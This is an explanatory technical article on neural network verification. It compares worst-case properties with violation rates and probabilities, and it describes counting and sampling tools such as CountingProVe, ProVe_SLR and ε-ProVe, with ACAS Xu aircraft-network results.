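# Quantitative and probabilistic specifications for neural networks as alternatives to worst-case properties

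## What does a probabilistic property say that a worst-case property does not?

Researchers in neural network verification try to prove statements about how a trained network behaves. A typical statement is that a network steering a small robot by laser distance readings never chooses to drive forward when the readings straight ahead show an obstacle close by. Testers can try thousands of such readings, but a proof covers all of them.

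Most research in the field has dealt with worst-case properties, which hold only if no input in a specified set makes the network misbehave. A smaller body of work deals with quantitative and probabilistic properties, which concern the fraction of the set on which the network misbehaves, or the probability of misbehaviour when inputs follow a given distribution. An engineer who learns that a robot drives into an obstacle for one sensor reading in a million may well make a different decision from one who learns only that it does so for some reading.

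### Inputs, outputs and the condition between them

A trained network is a function $f$ that maps a list of $n$ numbers to a list of $m$ numbers. The inputs may be the brightness of each pixel in a photograph, or the positions and speeds of two aircraft. The outputs are often scores, one for each possible label or action, and the network's decision is the label or action with the highest score. Each layer between the inputs and outputs computes weighted sums of the previous layer's values and then applies a simple non-linear function to each sum. Verification research usually uses the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves other numbers unchanged.

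A property joins a condition on the inputs to a condition on the outputs. Write $X$ for the set of inputs that meet the input condition and $Q$ for the set of acceptable outputs. The worst-case property is then

$$\forall x \in X:\quad f(x) \in Q .$$

The robot example comes from *Scaling #DNN-Verification Tools with Efficient Bound Propagation and Parallel Computing* (Marzari, Roncolato and Farinelli, 2023). $X$ contains every laser scan whose frontal readings lie between 0.01 and 0.05, where 0 is the closest distance, and $Q$ contains every action except "forward". A violating input is an input in $X$ whose output is not in $Q$. One violating input refutes the property, however unlikely that input is.

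The most studied worst-case property is local robustness. Take one input $x_0$, say a photograph of a cat, and require that no small change to it alters the label:

$$\forall x:\quad \|x - x_0\| \le \varepsilon \;\Rightarrow\; f(x) = f(x_0),$$

where $f(x)$ stands for the label and $\|\cdot\|$ measures distance. The inputs within distance $\varepsilon$ of $x_0$ form a norm ball. If distance means the largest change to any single pixel, the ball contains every image that one can reach by moving each pixel up or down by at most $\varepsilon$.

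Local robustness covers only the chosen $x_0$, and Mangal, Nori and Orso (2019), in *Robustness of Neural Networks*, complain that researchers pick such inputs ad hoc. Global robustness avoids this choice by requiring the same label for every pair of inputs within distance $\varepsilon$ of each other. On a connected input space, though, only a classifier that gives every input the same label can satisfy it. Any other classifier has a boundary between labels, and two inputs on either side of that boundary can be arbitrarily close together.

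### Why the yes/no query became the standard

To check a worst-case property, a verifier negates it and searches for a counterexample, an input $x \in X$ with $f(x) \notin Q$. It reports "satisfiable" (SAT) if one exists, usually along with that input, and "unsatisfiable" (UNSAT) if none does. A ReLU either passes its input through or outputs zero, so a ReLU network amounts to a set of linear equations with case distinctions, a kind of problem that existing constraint solvers from software verification already accepted. Anyone can check a SAT answer by running the network once on the reported input, and an UNSAT answer proves the property for infinitely many inputs.

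The search is still hard. According to *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026), the paper that introduced the solver Reluplex showed that the problem is NP-complete for ReLU networks, so every known method that always reaches an answer can take time exponential in the size of the network. Bound propagation made larger networks practical to verify by computing guaranteed lower and upper limits on the outputs for a whole region of inputs, layer by layer.

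A network with two inputs and two hidden units can illustrate branch and bound, which splits the input region and bounds the output on each part. Let the hidden units be $h_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2)$ and $h_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2 - x_1)$, and let the output be $h_1 + h_2$, which equals $|x_1 - x_2|$. Suppose that the inputs range over the unit square and that the output must never exceed 1.5. Each difference lies between −1 and 1, so each hidden unit lies between 0 and 1, and the output lies between 0 and 2. This bound is too loose to prove the property because the calculation treats the hidden units as independent, although they can never both be positive. If the square is cut in half at $x_1 = 0.5$, one hidden unit is at most 0.5 and the other at most 1 in each half, so the output is at most 1.5, which proves the property. Such a search can stop at the first violating input it finds,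 whereas, as Marzari and colleagues point out, an exact count of the violating inputs has to cover every part.

Common formats and an annual contest then entrenched the yes/no form. Before 2020, each verifier had its own way of writing down networks and properties. The VNN-LIB language replaced these with one format for properties, and ONNX (Open Neural Network Exchange) did the same for networks. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) describes VNN-LIB as the de facto standard and as a subset of the language that general constraint solvers read, restricted to linear arithmetic. The 2025 contest had eight teams, 16 regular benchmarks and nine extended ones (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). The 2026 contest used the same two formats and compared tools on scalability and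 speed (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*). A research group that wants to show progress can therefore test its tool on existing worst-case queries and compare it with competing tools.

*VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) extends the language with queries over several networks at once, access to hidden layers, explicit number types and a formal meaning for every construct. Under that meaning, a query is still satisfied if at least one input makes all the assertions true. The grammar has comparisons, sums, products, "and" and "or", but no way to name an input distribution, count solutions or state how many violations are tolerable.

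### One counterexample against 8,951

*The #DNN-Verification Problem* (Marzari, Corsi and colleagues, 2023) gives a small example of what the yes/no answer leaves out. The network has two inputs, two hidden ReLU units and one output, and the property requires an output of at least 0 everywhere on the unit square. For the input (1, 0), the weighted sums in the hidden layer are 5 and −1, which ReLU turns into 5 and 0, and the output is −5. Because this input violates the property, the verifier reports SAT and the worst-case analysis ends.

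Next they lay a grid of step 0.01 over the square, which gives 101 × 101 = 10,201 points. The output is negative, violating the property, at 8,951 of them, or 87.7%. The verifier would have returned the same answer, with the same counterexample, for a network that failed only at (1, 0).

This lost information matters most to someone choosing between imperfect networks. The same paper reports three further two-input networks, each with two hidden layers of 32 units, that violate the same property on 20.78%, 55.22% and 68.05% of the input set. A yes/no verifier labels all three "unsafe". On ACAS Xu, a standard benchmark family of networks for aircraft collision avoidance, a worst-case tool returns one violating input for a certain network and property. For the same pair, Marzari and colleagues obtain a lower bound of 23,547 violating inputs on a grid with three decimal places, at a confidence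 of at least 99%. *Analyzing Adversarial Inputs in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) likewise notes that, for networks that control agents, a SAT answer alone does not show whether the agent breaks the rule nearly always or only in extremely rare cases.

### Shares, probabilities and thresholds

The quantity behind the 87.7% is the violation rate. For a finite set of inputs it is a ratio of counts:

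$$\mathrm{VR} = \frac{|\{x \in X : f(x) \notin Q\}|}{|X|} .$$

On a continuous set both counts are infinite, so we use volumes instead. The rate is more informative than the count because the count depends on the grid spacing. Reducing the step from 0.01 to 0.001 increases the number of points in the unit square from 10,201 to 1,002,001, so the toy network would have roughly a hundred times as many violating points, but the rate would barely change.

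A violation rate gives every part of $X$ the same weight. Real inputs are rarely so even, and the violation probability allows for that by means of an input distribution $D$ with density $p$. Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018), in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, describe the violation by a function $s$ that is zero or more exactly when the property fails. The violation probability is the integral of the violation indicator, which equals 1 on violating inputs and 0 on all others, against the density:

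$$P_{x \sim D}\big(s(x) \ge 0\big) = \int_X \mathbf{1}\{s(x) \ge 0\}\, p(x)\, dx .$$

For a classifier whose correct label is $c$, $s(x)$ is the highest score among the other labels minus the score of $c$. If the correct label scores 4.0 and its nearest rival 3.2, then $s = -0.8$ and the input satisfies the property. If a perturbation changes these scores to 3.5 and 3.6, then $s = 0.1$ and the perturbed input violates the property. When $D$ is uniform on $X$, the violation probability equals the violation rate.

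Neither number is yet a property that a network can pass or fail. A threshold $\theta$ makes it one: the network passes if

$$P_{x \sim D}\big(f(x) \notin Q\big) \le \theta .$$

Baluta, Chua and colleagues (2020), in *Scalable Quantitative Verification For Deep Neural Networks*, build their verifier around this form and add a margin $\eta$, because no amount of sampling can distinguish a probability exactly at the threshold from one just above it. With $\theta = 0.1$ and $\eta = 0.001$, the verifier should answer "yes" for a network whose violation probability is 0.09 and "no" for one at 0.11. They guarantee nothing about the answer for a network at 0.1005, which lies between $\theta$ and $\theta + \eta$.

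Applied to a single input $x_0$, the same definitions give a probabilistic counterpart of local robustness. Let $X$ be the norm ball around $x_0$ and let $D$ be uniform on it. The violation probability is then the share of the ball on which the label changes, which Baluta and colleagues call adversarial density. It can rank classifiers differently from the more familiar measure, the distance from $x_0$ to the nearest violating input. In their example, one classifier's nearest mistake is further from the input, but it mislabels more than half of the ball, while another has a closer mistake but mislabels only a small part of the ball. Which one is better depends on the use. The classifier with the lower density is better for randomized smoothing, a defence that classifies by majority vote over noisy copies of the input.

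Adversarial density still belongs to one input. A statement about the network as a whole needs a second level, for the inputs that people actually present to it. Write $\rho(x)$ for the adversarial density around $x$. The two-level property is

$$P_{x \sim D}\big(\rho(x) \le \theta\big) \ge 1 - \kappa ,$$

or in words: for most inputs, most perturbations are harmless. Here $\theta$ limits the share of bad perturbations around an input, and $\kappa$ limits the share of inputs at which that limit may fail. Setting $\theta$ to zero comes close to a mixed property that is common in robustness research, where a probability over inputs surrounds a worst-case demand on each norm ball.

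Mangal and colleagues combine the two levels into a single probability. Their probabilistic robustness draws two inputs from $D$ and requires that, if the inputs lie within distance $\delta$ of each other, the outputs differ by no more than $k$ times the distance between the inputs with conditional probability at least $1 - \epsilon$. Both inputs come from the real distribution, so the "perturbed" input is realistic and not an arbitrary point of a ball. But a single probability averages over inputs, which hides how failures are distributed. Suppose that one network gets every perturbation wrong around 1% of its inputs and none elsewhere, and that another gets 1% of perturbations wrong around every input. Averaging density over inputs gives 1% for both, whereas the two-level property with $\theta = 0.1\%$ and $\kappa = 1\%$ accepts the first network and rejects the second.

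Each of the two forms implies a version of the other. If the average of $\rho(x)$ over $D$ is at most $\mu$, then by Markov's inequality at most a share $\mu/\theta$ of inputs have a density above $\theta$. For example, an average of 0.01% guarantees that no more than 1% of inputs have a density above 1%. Conversely, the two-level property limits the average to $\kappa + (1-\kappa)\theta$, which is 1.99% for $\kappa = \theta = 1\%$.

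### Probability zero and no violation at all

If a worst-case property holds on $X$, the violation indicator is 0 everywhere on $X$, so its integral, the violation probability, is 0 under every distribution on $X$. The worst-case property therefore implies every thresholded property, however small the threshold.

The converse fails for any one continuous distribution. For example, suppose the output of the network above that computes $|x_1 - x_2|$ must be strictly greater than 0 on the unit square. The network violates this property at infinitely many inputs, since its output is 0 everywhere on the diagonal $x_1 = x_2$. But the diagonal has no area, so the violation probability under the uniform distribution is exactly 0. On a grid of step 0.01, the diagonal contains 101 of the 10,201 points, about 1%. This share falls to about 0.1% at step 0.001 and keeps shrinking as the grid gets finer.

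Webb and colleagues equate a zero integral with a formally verified network, but the integral can be zero even when some inputs violate the property. Networks built from ReLU layers are continuous functions, so if an output lies strictly on the wrong side of a limit, the outputs for all sufficiently close inputs do too, and the violating inputs fill a region with positive volume. Under the uniform distribution, the integral can therefore miss violations only when all the violating outputs lie exactly on the limit, as they do for inputs on the diagonal. Many more violations can go uncounted when the distribution gives no weight to some part of $X$. If $D$ describes ordinary photographs, an image that no camera would ever produce can violate the property and add nothing to the integral.

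A set of violating inputs can also have positive volume and still be far too small to notice. Suppose the violating inputs for a 784-pixel image form a cube whose sides are half as long as those of the surrounding norm ball (measured by the largest change to any pixel). The cube takes up $2^{-784}$ of the ball's volume, roughly one part in $10^{236}$, so the network would meet any threshold in practical use.

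A worst-case property holds if and only if the violation probability is zero under every distribution on $X$. If any input $x^*$ violates the property, the distribution that always produces $x^*$ has violation probability 1. One can therefore read a worst-case property as a probabilistic property in which an opponent chooses the distribution after seeing the network, rather than one in which the distribution is fixed beforehand.

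### Where the probability comes from

Published guarantees often include a percentage with little indication of what is random. The randomness could come from any of four sources, which are easy to confuse because their formulas look alike.

In all the definitions above, the network is fixed and the input varies. Each input either violates the property or does not, and the probability is how often violating inputs occur under the chosen distribution. The probability is only as meaningful as that distribution, even when the distribution is uniform.

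The network itself may also be random. A Bayesian neural network keeps a distribution over its weights and samples from it, and some defences add random noise to each input before classifying it. With $r$ for the network's own random draws, the output is $f_r(x)$, and a given input may fail in three runs out of ten. "Violating input" then no longer has a yes/no meaning. One can ask for a small failure probability over $x$ and $r$ together, or for the stricter

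$$\forall x \in X:\quad P_r\big(f_r(x) \notin Q\big) \le \theta ,$$

which is worst-case in the inputs and probabilistic in the network. The method of Baluta and colleagues covers networks with randomness of their own, provided that a run does not reuse results from earlier runs.

Verifiers that work by sampling bring in a probability of another kind. They draw random inputs, observe what happens and infer a bound, and an unlucky draw can make the bound wrong. Confidence is the chance, over the verifier's own sampling, that the bound it reports is correct. The arithmetic is short. If less than a share $R$ of a region is safe, then $n$ independent uniform samples all come out safe with probability below $R^n$. So $n$ clean samples justify the claim "at least a share $R$ is safe" with confidence

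$$\alpha = 1 - R^n .$$

Ten samples with no violations give 99.9% confidence that at least 50% of a region is safe ($1 - 0.5^{10} \approx 0.999$). Showing that at least 99.9% of the region is safe, at the same confidence, takes 6,905 such samples. *Enumerating Safe Regions in Deep Neural Networks with Provable Probabilistic Guarantees* (Marzari, Corsi and colleagues, 2023) sets the confidence and the safe proportion separately, aiming for 99.9% confidence that at least 99.5% of each region it labels safe is actually safe. The formula gives 1,379 samples for a single region, but the paper uses 3,500 per region because one run may label thousands of regions and the confidence has to hold for all of them together. More samples raise the confidence or tighten the bound, but they don't change the network's violation rate.

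Training is the remaining source. Engineers obtain a network from a sample of data, and from random starting weights and a random order of examples besides, so another sample would have produced another network. Learning theory proves guarantees about this process, of the form

$$P_{S}\Big( P_{x \sim D}\big(f_S(x) \notin Q\big) \le \theta \Big) \ge 1 - \delta ,$$

where $S$ is the training set and $f_S$ the network that results from it. The $\delta$ here is the chance of an unlucky training set. In a sampling verifier the same letter usually stands for the chance of an unlucky test sample. A guarantee about training concerns the procedure, and it can be true while the particular network on someone's desk is one of the bad draws. Verification of a finished network has the opposite limit: its result holds for that one set of weights, and it lapses when the engineers retrain.

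## How are violating inputs counted?

A fixed network has a definite violation rate on a fixed input set, so one can try to compute it exactly. Marzari and colleagues named this task #DNN-Verification in 2023 (# means "number of"). An instance has the same parts as a yes/no query, but the answer is the size of $\Gamma$, the set of violating inputs. This size is the numerator of the violation rate.

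The size of the set of violating inputs can again be a number of grid points or a volume. Marzari and colleagues assume a grid because computers store only finitely many digits, but they say their method also works without one if the underlying solver can handle continuous regions. Raw counts are easy to get wrong. The paper reports 23,547 violating inputs for one ACAS Xu network, which is 2.35% of 1,002,001, the size of a grid over two inputs. ACAS Xu networks have five inputs, so the true number of violating grid points must be far larger, and the 2.35% is a better figure to use than the count.

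### Why counting is harder than searching

The class NP contains yes/no problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution quickly, meaning in time polynomial in the size of the problem. The class #P (pronounced "sharp P") contains the corresponding counting problems, which ask how many solutions exist. A counting problem is #P-complete if it belongs to #P and every other problem in #P can be translated into it in polynomial time. Counting solutions can be hard even when finding one is easy. For example, a computer can quickly find one way to match workers to jobs that they can do, but counting all such matchings is #P-complete.

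To show that #DNN-Verification is #P-complete, Marzari and colleagues reuse the construction that proved the yes/no problem NP-complete. It turns a logical formula into a network. Take the formula

$$(a \vee b \vee c) \wedge (\neg a \vee \neg b \vee \neg c),$$

which is true unless $a$, $b$ and $c$ all have the same value. Let the network's inputs be 0 for false and 1 for true. Then $1 - a$ computes "not $a$", and for a clause with terms $q_1, q_2, q_3$ the expression

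$$1 - \mathrm{ReLU}\big(1 - (q_1 + q_2 + q_3)\big)$$

equals 1 if at least one term is 1, and 0 otherwise. The last layer adds the two clause values, so the output is 2 exactly when the whole formula is true. If we declare an output of 2 to be a violation, six of the eight possible inputs violate the property, and these are the six assignments that make the formula true. Every satisfying assignment corresponds to one violating input and the other way round, so anyone who can count violations can count satisfying assignments, a problem that Leslie Valiant proved #P-complete in 1979.

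The one-to-one match depends on restricting the inputs to 0 and 1, as the proof does. The input (0.5, 0.5, 0.5) also produces an output of 2, but it doesn't correspond to any assignment. The theorem is therefore about finite input sets.

Counting violating inputs approximately is still hard if the estimate must be within a fixed factor of the true count. An estimate within a factor of two is zero only when the true count is zero, so it also determines whether any violating input exists. No deterministic polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a constant factor unless P = NP. Baluta, Shen and colleagues (2019), in *Quantitative Verification of Neural Networks And its Security Applications*, similarly conclude that no randomized algorithm, including plain sampling, can guarantee an arbitrarily chosen factor in polynomial time unless NP equals RP, the class of problems that random guessing solves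 efficiently. Few researchers expect either equality to hold. Estimating the violation rate to within a fixed margin, such as one percentage point, is much easier, and random testing can do it.

### Binarized networks came first

The 2019 paper did the reverse of the hardness proof and turned networks into formulas. It dealt with binarized neural networks, whose weights are +1 or −1 and whose units each output one of two values. If the inputs are also bits, the input set is finite without a grid, and each unit is equivalent to a condition of the form "at least $c$ of these bits are 1". The tool, NPAQ, writes the network and the property as one logical formula and passes it to a program that approximately counts the satisfying assignments.

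The translation must not change the number of solutions. Standard encodings introduce helper variables, and if a helper can be true or false for the same input, the formula has two solutions for that one input. Baluta and colleagues give the example of $x_1 + x_3 \ge 2$. Only one setting of the two bits satisfies it, but its usual encoding has two solutions. NPAQ avoids this problem by counting only distinct settings of the original variables.

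The counting program scatters the solutions at random into many buckets of roughly equal size, lists the solutions in one bucket and multiplies by the number of buckets. Its result $r$ satisfies

$$\frac{|\Gamma|}{1+\epsilon} \le r \le (1+\epsilon)\,|\Gamma| \quad\text{with probability at least } 1 - \delta .$$

The experiments used $\epsilon = 0.8$ and $\delta = 0.2$, so each estimate had at least an 80% chance of being within a factor of 1.8 of the true count. The team trained 84 networks with 6,280 to 51,410 parameters on small black-and-white images of digits and on census records. NPAQ finished 1,025 of 1,056 counting problems within 24 hours each, including some over input spaces with $2^{96}$ members.

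NPAQ was used to compare four network designs by their number of adversarial inputs. For each of 30 test images, it counted the ways of flipping a few of the 100 pixels that would change the label. The paper concludes that the most accurate design (88% on the test set) also has the most adversarial inputs. Its figures support this only for five flipped pixels, where 17 of that design's 30 counts timed out. For four flips or fewer, a design with 79% accuracy has more. With at most two flips, the average counts range from 518 to 789 out of 5,051 possible images. That ratio of 1.5 is within the tolerance of 1.8, so the guarantee alone does not rank the designs. The counts are probably more accurate than guaranteed, since tightening $\epsilon$ to 0.1 on three other formulas changed the results by less than 10%. The 5,051 images are also few enough to run through the network one by one for an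 exact count.

Zhang and colleagues followed in 2021 with BDD4BNN, which represents a binarized network as binary decision diagrams, graphs of yes/no tests on the input bits. One pass through a diagram gives an exact count, but diagrams can grow very large. Neither tool works on ordinary networks, and rounding an ordinary network's weights to +1 and −1 produces a different network. Marzari and colleagues, citing Zhang's group, point out that this rounding generally does not preserve the violating inputs.

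### Splitting until every region is pure

For ordinary networks, the exact algorithm uses a yes/no verifier as a subroutine. It runs up to two queries on each region, starting with the whole input set. The violation query searches for an input that breaks the property. If none exists, the region adds nothing to the count. Otherwise, the safety query searches for an input that satisfies the property. If none exists, every input in the region is violating, so the algorithm adds the region's full size to the count. If both searches succeed, the algorithm cuts the region in half and repeats the process on each half.

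For example, suppose the output of the network that computes $|x_1 - x_2|$ must not exceed 0.5 on the unit square. The violating inputs fill two triangles in opposite corners, with a total area of 0.25. If the square is cut into four equal squares, the two along the diagonal $x_1 = x_2$ are safe because the difference there never exceeds 0.5. The other two are mixed, containing both safe and violating inputs. Cutting a mixed square into four gives one safe square, one violating square and two smaller mixed ones (ignoring single corner points, which have no area). After ten rounds of cutting, 1,024 mixed squares remain, covering about 0.1% of the original area.

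For volumes, this process never ends, because the edge of the violating region runs diagonally and no finite set of axis-aligned boxes fits it exactly. On a grid, it stops when each box holds a single point. The number of mixed boxes doubles with each round in two dimensions, but in five dimensions it can grow about sixteenfold per round, reaching roughly $10^{12}$ after ten rounds.

The exact counter took 234, 196 and 210 minutes on the two-input networks with violation rates of 20.78%, 55.22% and 68.05%, respectively. It had not finished after 24 hours on networks of the same kind with five inputs.

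The two-input times look even worse compared with brute force. At the paper's grid step of 0.001, the unit square has about a million points, and Marzari and colleagues later ran a million inputs through a larger network in 0.6 seconds. For two inputs, three hours of solver time has no advantage over trying every grid point. With five inputs, the grid has about $10^{15}$ points, which would take 19 years at the same speed, so a cleverer method would be useful.

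### Counting one random piece

CountingProVe, Marzari and colleagues' approximate method, counts the violating inputs exactly in one small piece of the input set and scales up the result. A run starts with the whole set and repeats the following steps.

1. Draw a large number of random inputs (1.5 to 3 million in the experiments) and keep the violating ones.
2. Choose one input dimension, taking the dimensions in turn, and cut the current box at the median of the violating samples, so that about half of the violations fall on each side.
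3. Toss a fair coin, keep the side that it selects and discard the other.

After $s$ cuts the remaining box, the leaf, is small enough for an exact count. Let $\alpha_i$ be the share of the box that survived cut $i$, and let $\mathrm{VR}_{\text{leaf}}$ be the violation rate in the leaf. The run's estimate is

$$\mathrm{VR}_{\text{run}} = 2^{\,s-\beta}\cdot \mathrm{VR}_{\text{leaf}}\cdot \prod_{i=1}^{s}\alpha_i .$$

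The product converts the leaf's rate into a share of the whole set, and $2^s$ compensates for the discarded halves. The factor $2^{-\beta}$ lowers the estimate slightly as a safety margin. After $t$ runs, CountingProVe reports the smallest estimate as a lower bound on the violation rate.

Suppose a network has one input, ranging from 0 to 1, and the method makes one cut. Violations fill the intervals from 0 to 0.2 and from 0.9 to 1, so the true rate is 30%. The median violation is at 0.15. With a cut there, if the coin selects the left side, the leaf covers 0.15 of the input range and has a violation rate of 100%. The estimate before the safety factor is then 2 × 1 × 0.15 = 30%. The right side also gives 30%. A badly placed cut at 0.5 gives 2 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 40% on the left and 2 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 20% on the right. Both estimates are wrong, but their average is still 30%.

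The proof rests on that average. Wherever the cuts fall, any particular violating input stays in the box with probability ½ at each cut, so it reaches the leaf with probability $2^{-s}$. Multiplying by $2^{s-\beta}$ gives the estimate an expected value of $2^{-\beta}\,\mathrm{VR}^*$, where $\mathrm{VR}^*$ is the true rate. Markov's inequality limits how often a non-negative quantity can reach a multiple of its mean, and here it gives

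$$P\big(\mathrm{VR}_{\text{run}} > \mathrm{VR}^*\big) \le \frac{2^{-\beta}\,\mathrm{VR}^*}{\mathrm{VR}^*} = 2^{-\beta}.$$

The smallest of $t$ estimates is too high only if all of them are, and the runs are independent, so the lower bound is wrong with probability at most $2^{-\beta t}$.

The experiments use $\beta = 0.02$ and $t = 350$. A single run may overshoot the true rate with probability up to $2^{-0.02}$, or 98.6%. The reported bound is the smallest of the 350 estimates, so it is wrong only if every run overshoots, which has probability at most $2^{-\beta t} = 2^{-7} = 1/128$, or about 0.8%. Poor medians cannot invalidate the bound, but they loosen it by spreading out the estimates, which puts the smallest far below the true rate. For the network with a true rate of 55.22%, half a million samples per cut gave an interval of 52.59% to 66.36%, and five million gave 54.17% to 56.42%.

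The proof needs an exact count in the leaf. For this step the paper uses ProVe, an earlier tool from the same group, which *Analyzing Adversarial Inputs in Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes as over-approximating the unsafe region. An overcount in the leaf would inflate the lower bound, possibly above the true count, although the effect is small if ProVe splits finely enough.

### Does the interval hold with 99% confidence?

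CountingProVe can also give an upper bound on the share of violating inputs. Running it on the opposite property gives a lower bound on the share of safe inputs, and subtracting that from 1 gives the upper bound. This bound is also wrong with probability at most 1/128. Marzari and colleagues state that the interval between the two bounds is correct with probability at least $1 - 2^{-\beta t}$, the same figure as for each bound alone.

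That step does not follow, because the interval is wrong if either bound is wrong. By the union bound, the chance of this can be as high as 2/128, or about 1.6%. Even if the two failures were independent, the confidence would be $(127/128)^2$, which is also about 98.4%. The proofs therefore support only 98.4% confidence for the intervals that the paper labels "≥ 99%". Using 383 runs per bound instead of 350 would bring the combined failure probability below 1%. Because Markov's inequality is usually very loose, the real failure rate is probably far below either figure.

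### Thirty-four aircraft networks

The main test was on the ACAS Xu networks, which have five inputs and six hidden layers of 50 ReLUs. Under Property 2, a network must not give "clear of conflict" the highest score when an intruder is far away and much slower than one's own aircraft. Marzari and colleagues report that 34 of the 45 networks violate this property, and they computed an interval for each, which took about four hours per network. The interval for network 2_7 is 2.35% to 5.22%, and the average width over the 34 networks is 2.83 percentage points.

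One reason for counting is to rank networks that all fail the yes/no test, but these intervals don't allow that. Among the 34 networks, the highest lower bound is 2.35% (network 2_7) and the lowest upper bound is 2.50% (network 3_2). Every interval therefore contains 2.4%, and no two networks can be ranked with the stated confidence. One of the 34, network 3_3, has an interval of 0% to 2.54% but does not violate the property, since the paper's own yes/no check found no violating input.

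Most of the gap between the lower and upper bounds comes from the safety factor. With $\beta = 0.02$, the upper bound for a network with no violations is $1 - 2^{-0.02}$, or 1.38%, even if the cuts are perfect. On property 3, which all 45 networks satisfy, the five reported upper bounds lie between 2.26% and 2.88%. Lowering the 1.38% to 0.1% would take $\beta \approx 0.0014$ and about 4,850 runs at the same confidence, 14 times as many. The lower bounds are much tighter because the factor reduces an already small number by only 1.4%.

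### Faster exact counts and lists of safe regions

Marzari and colleagues returned to exact counting in late 2023 with ProVe_SLR, which replaces the two solver queries with bound propagation. If the guaranteed output range for a box lies entirely on the wrong side of the limit, the whole box violates the property. If it lies entirely on the right side, the box is safe. Otherwise, ProVe_SLR splits the box. It sends all boxes at the same depth to a graphics processor together.

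"SLR" stands for symbolic linear relaxation, which keeps each bound as a linear expression in the inputs instead of a plain number. Suppose the value $z$ entering a ReLU can range from $l < 0$ to $u > 0$. The ReLU's output then lies between $\frac{u}{u-l}\,z$ and $\frac{u}{u-l}\,(z - l)$. In the $|x_1 - x_2|$ network, both hidden units receive values between −1 and 1, so their outputs are at most $(x_1 - x_2 + 1)/2$ and $(x_2 - x_1 + 1)/2$. The variables cancel when these bounds are added, which gives an upper bound of 1 on the network's output. This is the true maximum, whereas plain interval arithmetic gave a bound of 2. With tighter bounds, more boxes can be settled early, so fewer splits are needed.

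ProVe_SLR found exact violation rates for three ACAS Xu networks on which a plain version of the algorithm had timed out at 24 hours. It also computed the rate for a robot navigation network with 13 inputs, 22.13%, in 5 hours 41 minutes. Two of the five-input ACAS Xu networks took longer, so the number of inputs alone does not determine the running time. On a small three-input network, it found a violation rate of 0.00012%, although a million random samples had included no violations.

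Another successor, ε-ProVe, which Marzari and colleagues presented in the same year, gives up exactness for speed and returns a list of input boxes that it classifies as safe. It draws random inputs from each box and checks the smallest and largest outputs. If all sampled outputs are acceptable, the box joins the safe list, and if all are unacceptable, it joins the unsafe list. A box with both kinds is split in half and each half is tested the same way, down to a minimum size $\epsilon$. For the two-input network whose exact safe rate is 79.1%, ε-ProVe listed 335 safe boxes covering 78.50% of the square in 0.4 seconds, while the exact count took 234 minutes.

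In *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound*, Boetius, Leue and Sutter (2024) ran ε-ProVe on the three aircraft networks for which exact rates exist. The table compares their results with those of the other two methods, though the teams used different computers.

| Network | CountingProVe interval (about 4 hours) | ProVe_SLR exact rate | ε-ProVe upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
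| 4_3 | 1.30% to 3.61% | 1.43% (8 h 46 min) | 3.61% (65 s) |
| 4_9 | 0.10% to 2.61% | 0.15% (12 h 21 min) | 0.73% (20 s) |
| 5_8 | 1.96% to 4.65% | 2.20% (4 h 35 min) | 4.52% (57 s) |

All three exact rates lie inside CountingProVe's intervals and inside the bounds that Boetius and colleagues computed without sampling, so an error in the exact counts is unlikely. ε-ProVe's upper bounds are two to five times the true rates, but they took about a minute to compute and are no worse than CountingProVe's, so there is little reason to wait four hours for an upper bound alone.

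A box that ε-ProVe calls safe may still contain up to 0.5% violating inputs. So when ε-ProVe reports network 3_3 as 100% safe after 0.4 seconds, the sampling supports only a claim of at least 99.5%. In the paper, a conventional verifier confirmed the full 100%.

The paper also guarantees that the list covers most of the truly safe area. If boxes with sides of at least $k\epsilon$ can tile that area, the list covers at least $((k-2)/k)^d$ of it, where $d$ is the number of inputs. For $k = 100$ this is 90% with five inputs and 64% with 22. But the theorem assumes that the smallest box takes up more of the input set than the tolerated 0.5%. The experiments allow up to 18 halvings, which can produce boxes as small as about 1/262,000 of the input set, so the guarantee does not apply to them, and their good coverage is only an observation on the networks tested.

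### What people do with a count

To choose between networks that all fail the yes/no test, an engineer needs violation rates precise enough to tell them apart. ProVe_SLR provides these for the three aircraft networks. Network 4_9 violates property 2 on about a tenth as much of the input set as 4_3, and 5_8 is the worst of the three. The engineer would then prefer 4_9 if the other properties agree and it makes sense to weight all inputs equally. At four to twelve hours per network, comparing more than a few is slow, and an interval is enough only when the rates differ by more than its width.

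Marzari and colleagues also suggest using the violating inputs as extra training examples or as the basis for a shield, a separate program that overrides the network's decision in dangerous situations. A shield needs the locations of the violations, so it requires a list of boxes rather than just a violation rate. For ACAS Xu network 2_1, ε-ProVe found 2,462 safe boxes covering 97.47% of the input set, while the true safe share, estimated from a million random samples, is 99.25%. A shield that overrides the network everywhere outside those boxes would step in on 2.53% of the inputs, and in about 70% of those cases the network would have been right. Up to 0.5% of each safe box could still consist of violating inputs, which the shield would let through. Using ProVe_SLR's boxes would prevent this, but computing them would take hours.

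Such a map is more useful when violations cluster and stay in one place. *Analyzing Adversarial Inputs in Deep Reinforcement Learning* studied this with thousands of agents trained on a grid game and on robot navigation. Adversarial inputs were often concentrated in small regions that ordinary test runs were unlikely to reach. This favours a shield, which can leave the rest of the input space alone. The regions also moved unpredictably during training, so a map of one version of a network is of little use for the next, and engineers have to count again after retraining.

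## How can the probability of a violation be bounded with certainty?

An exact count has to settle every box along the boundary between safe and violating inputs, and the smallest boxes take up most of the time. Someone who only needs to know whether the violation probability is below 5% can often stop much earlier. Sound probabilistic verification divides the input space as an exact counter does, but adds up the probability of the settled boxes as it goes. The totals give lower and upper bounds on the violation probability that hold throughout the run.

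### A worked example on the unit square

Suppose a network takes two inputs, drawn uniformly from the unit square, and outputs $x_1 + x_2$. An output above 1.5 is a violation. Within any box of inputs, the output is smallest when both coordinates are smallest and largest when both are largest, so bound propagation gives the exact output range for this network.

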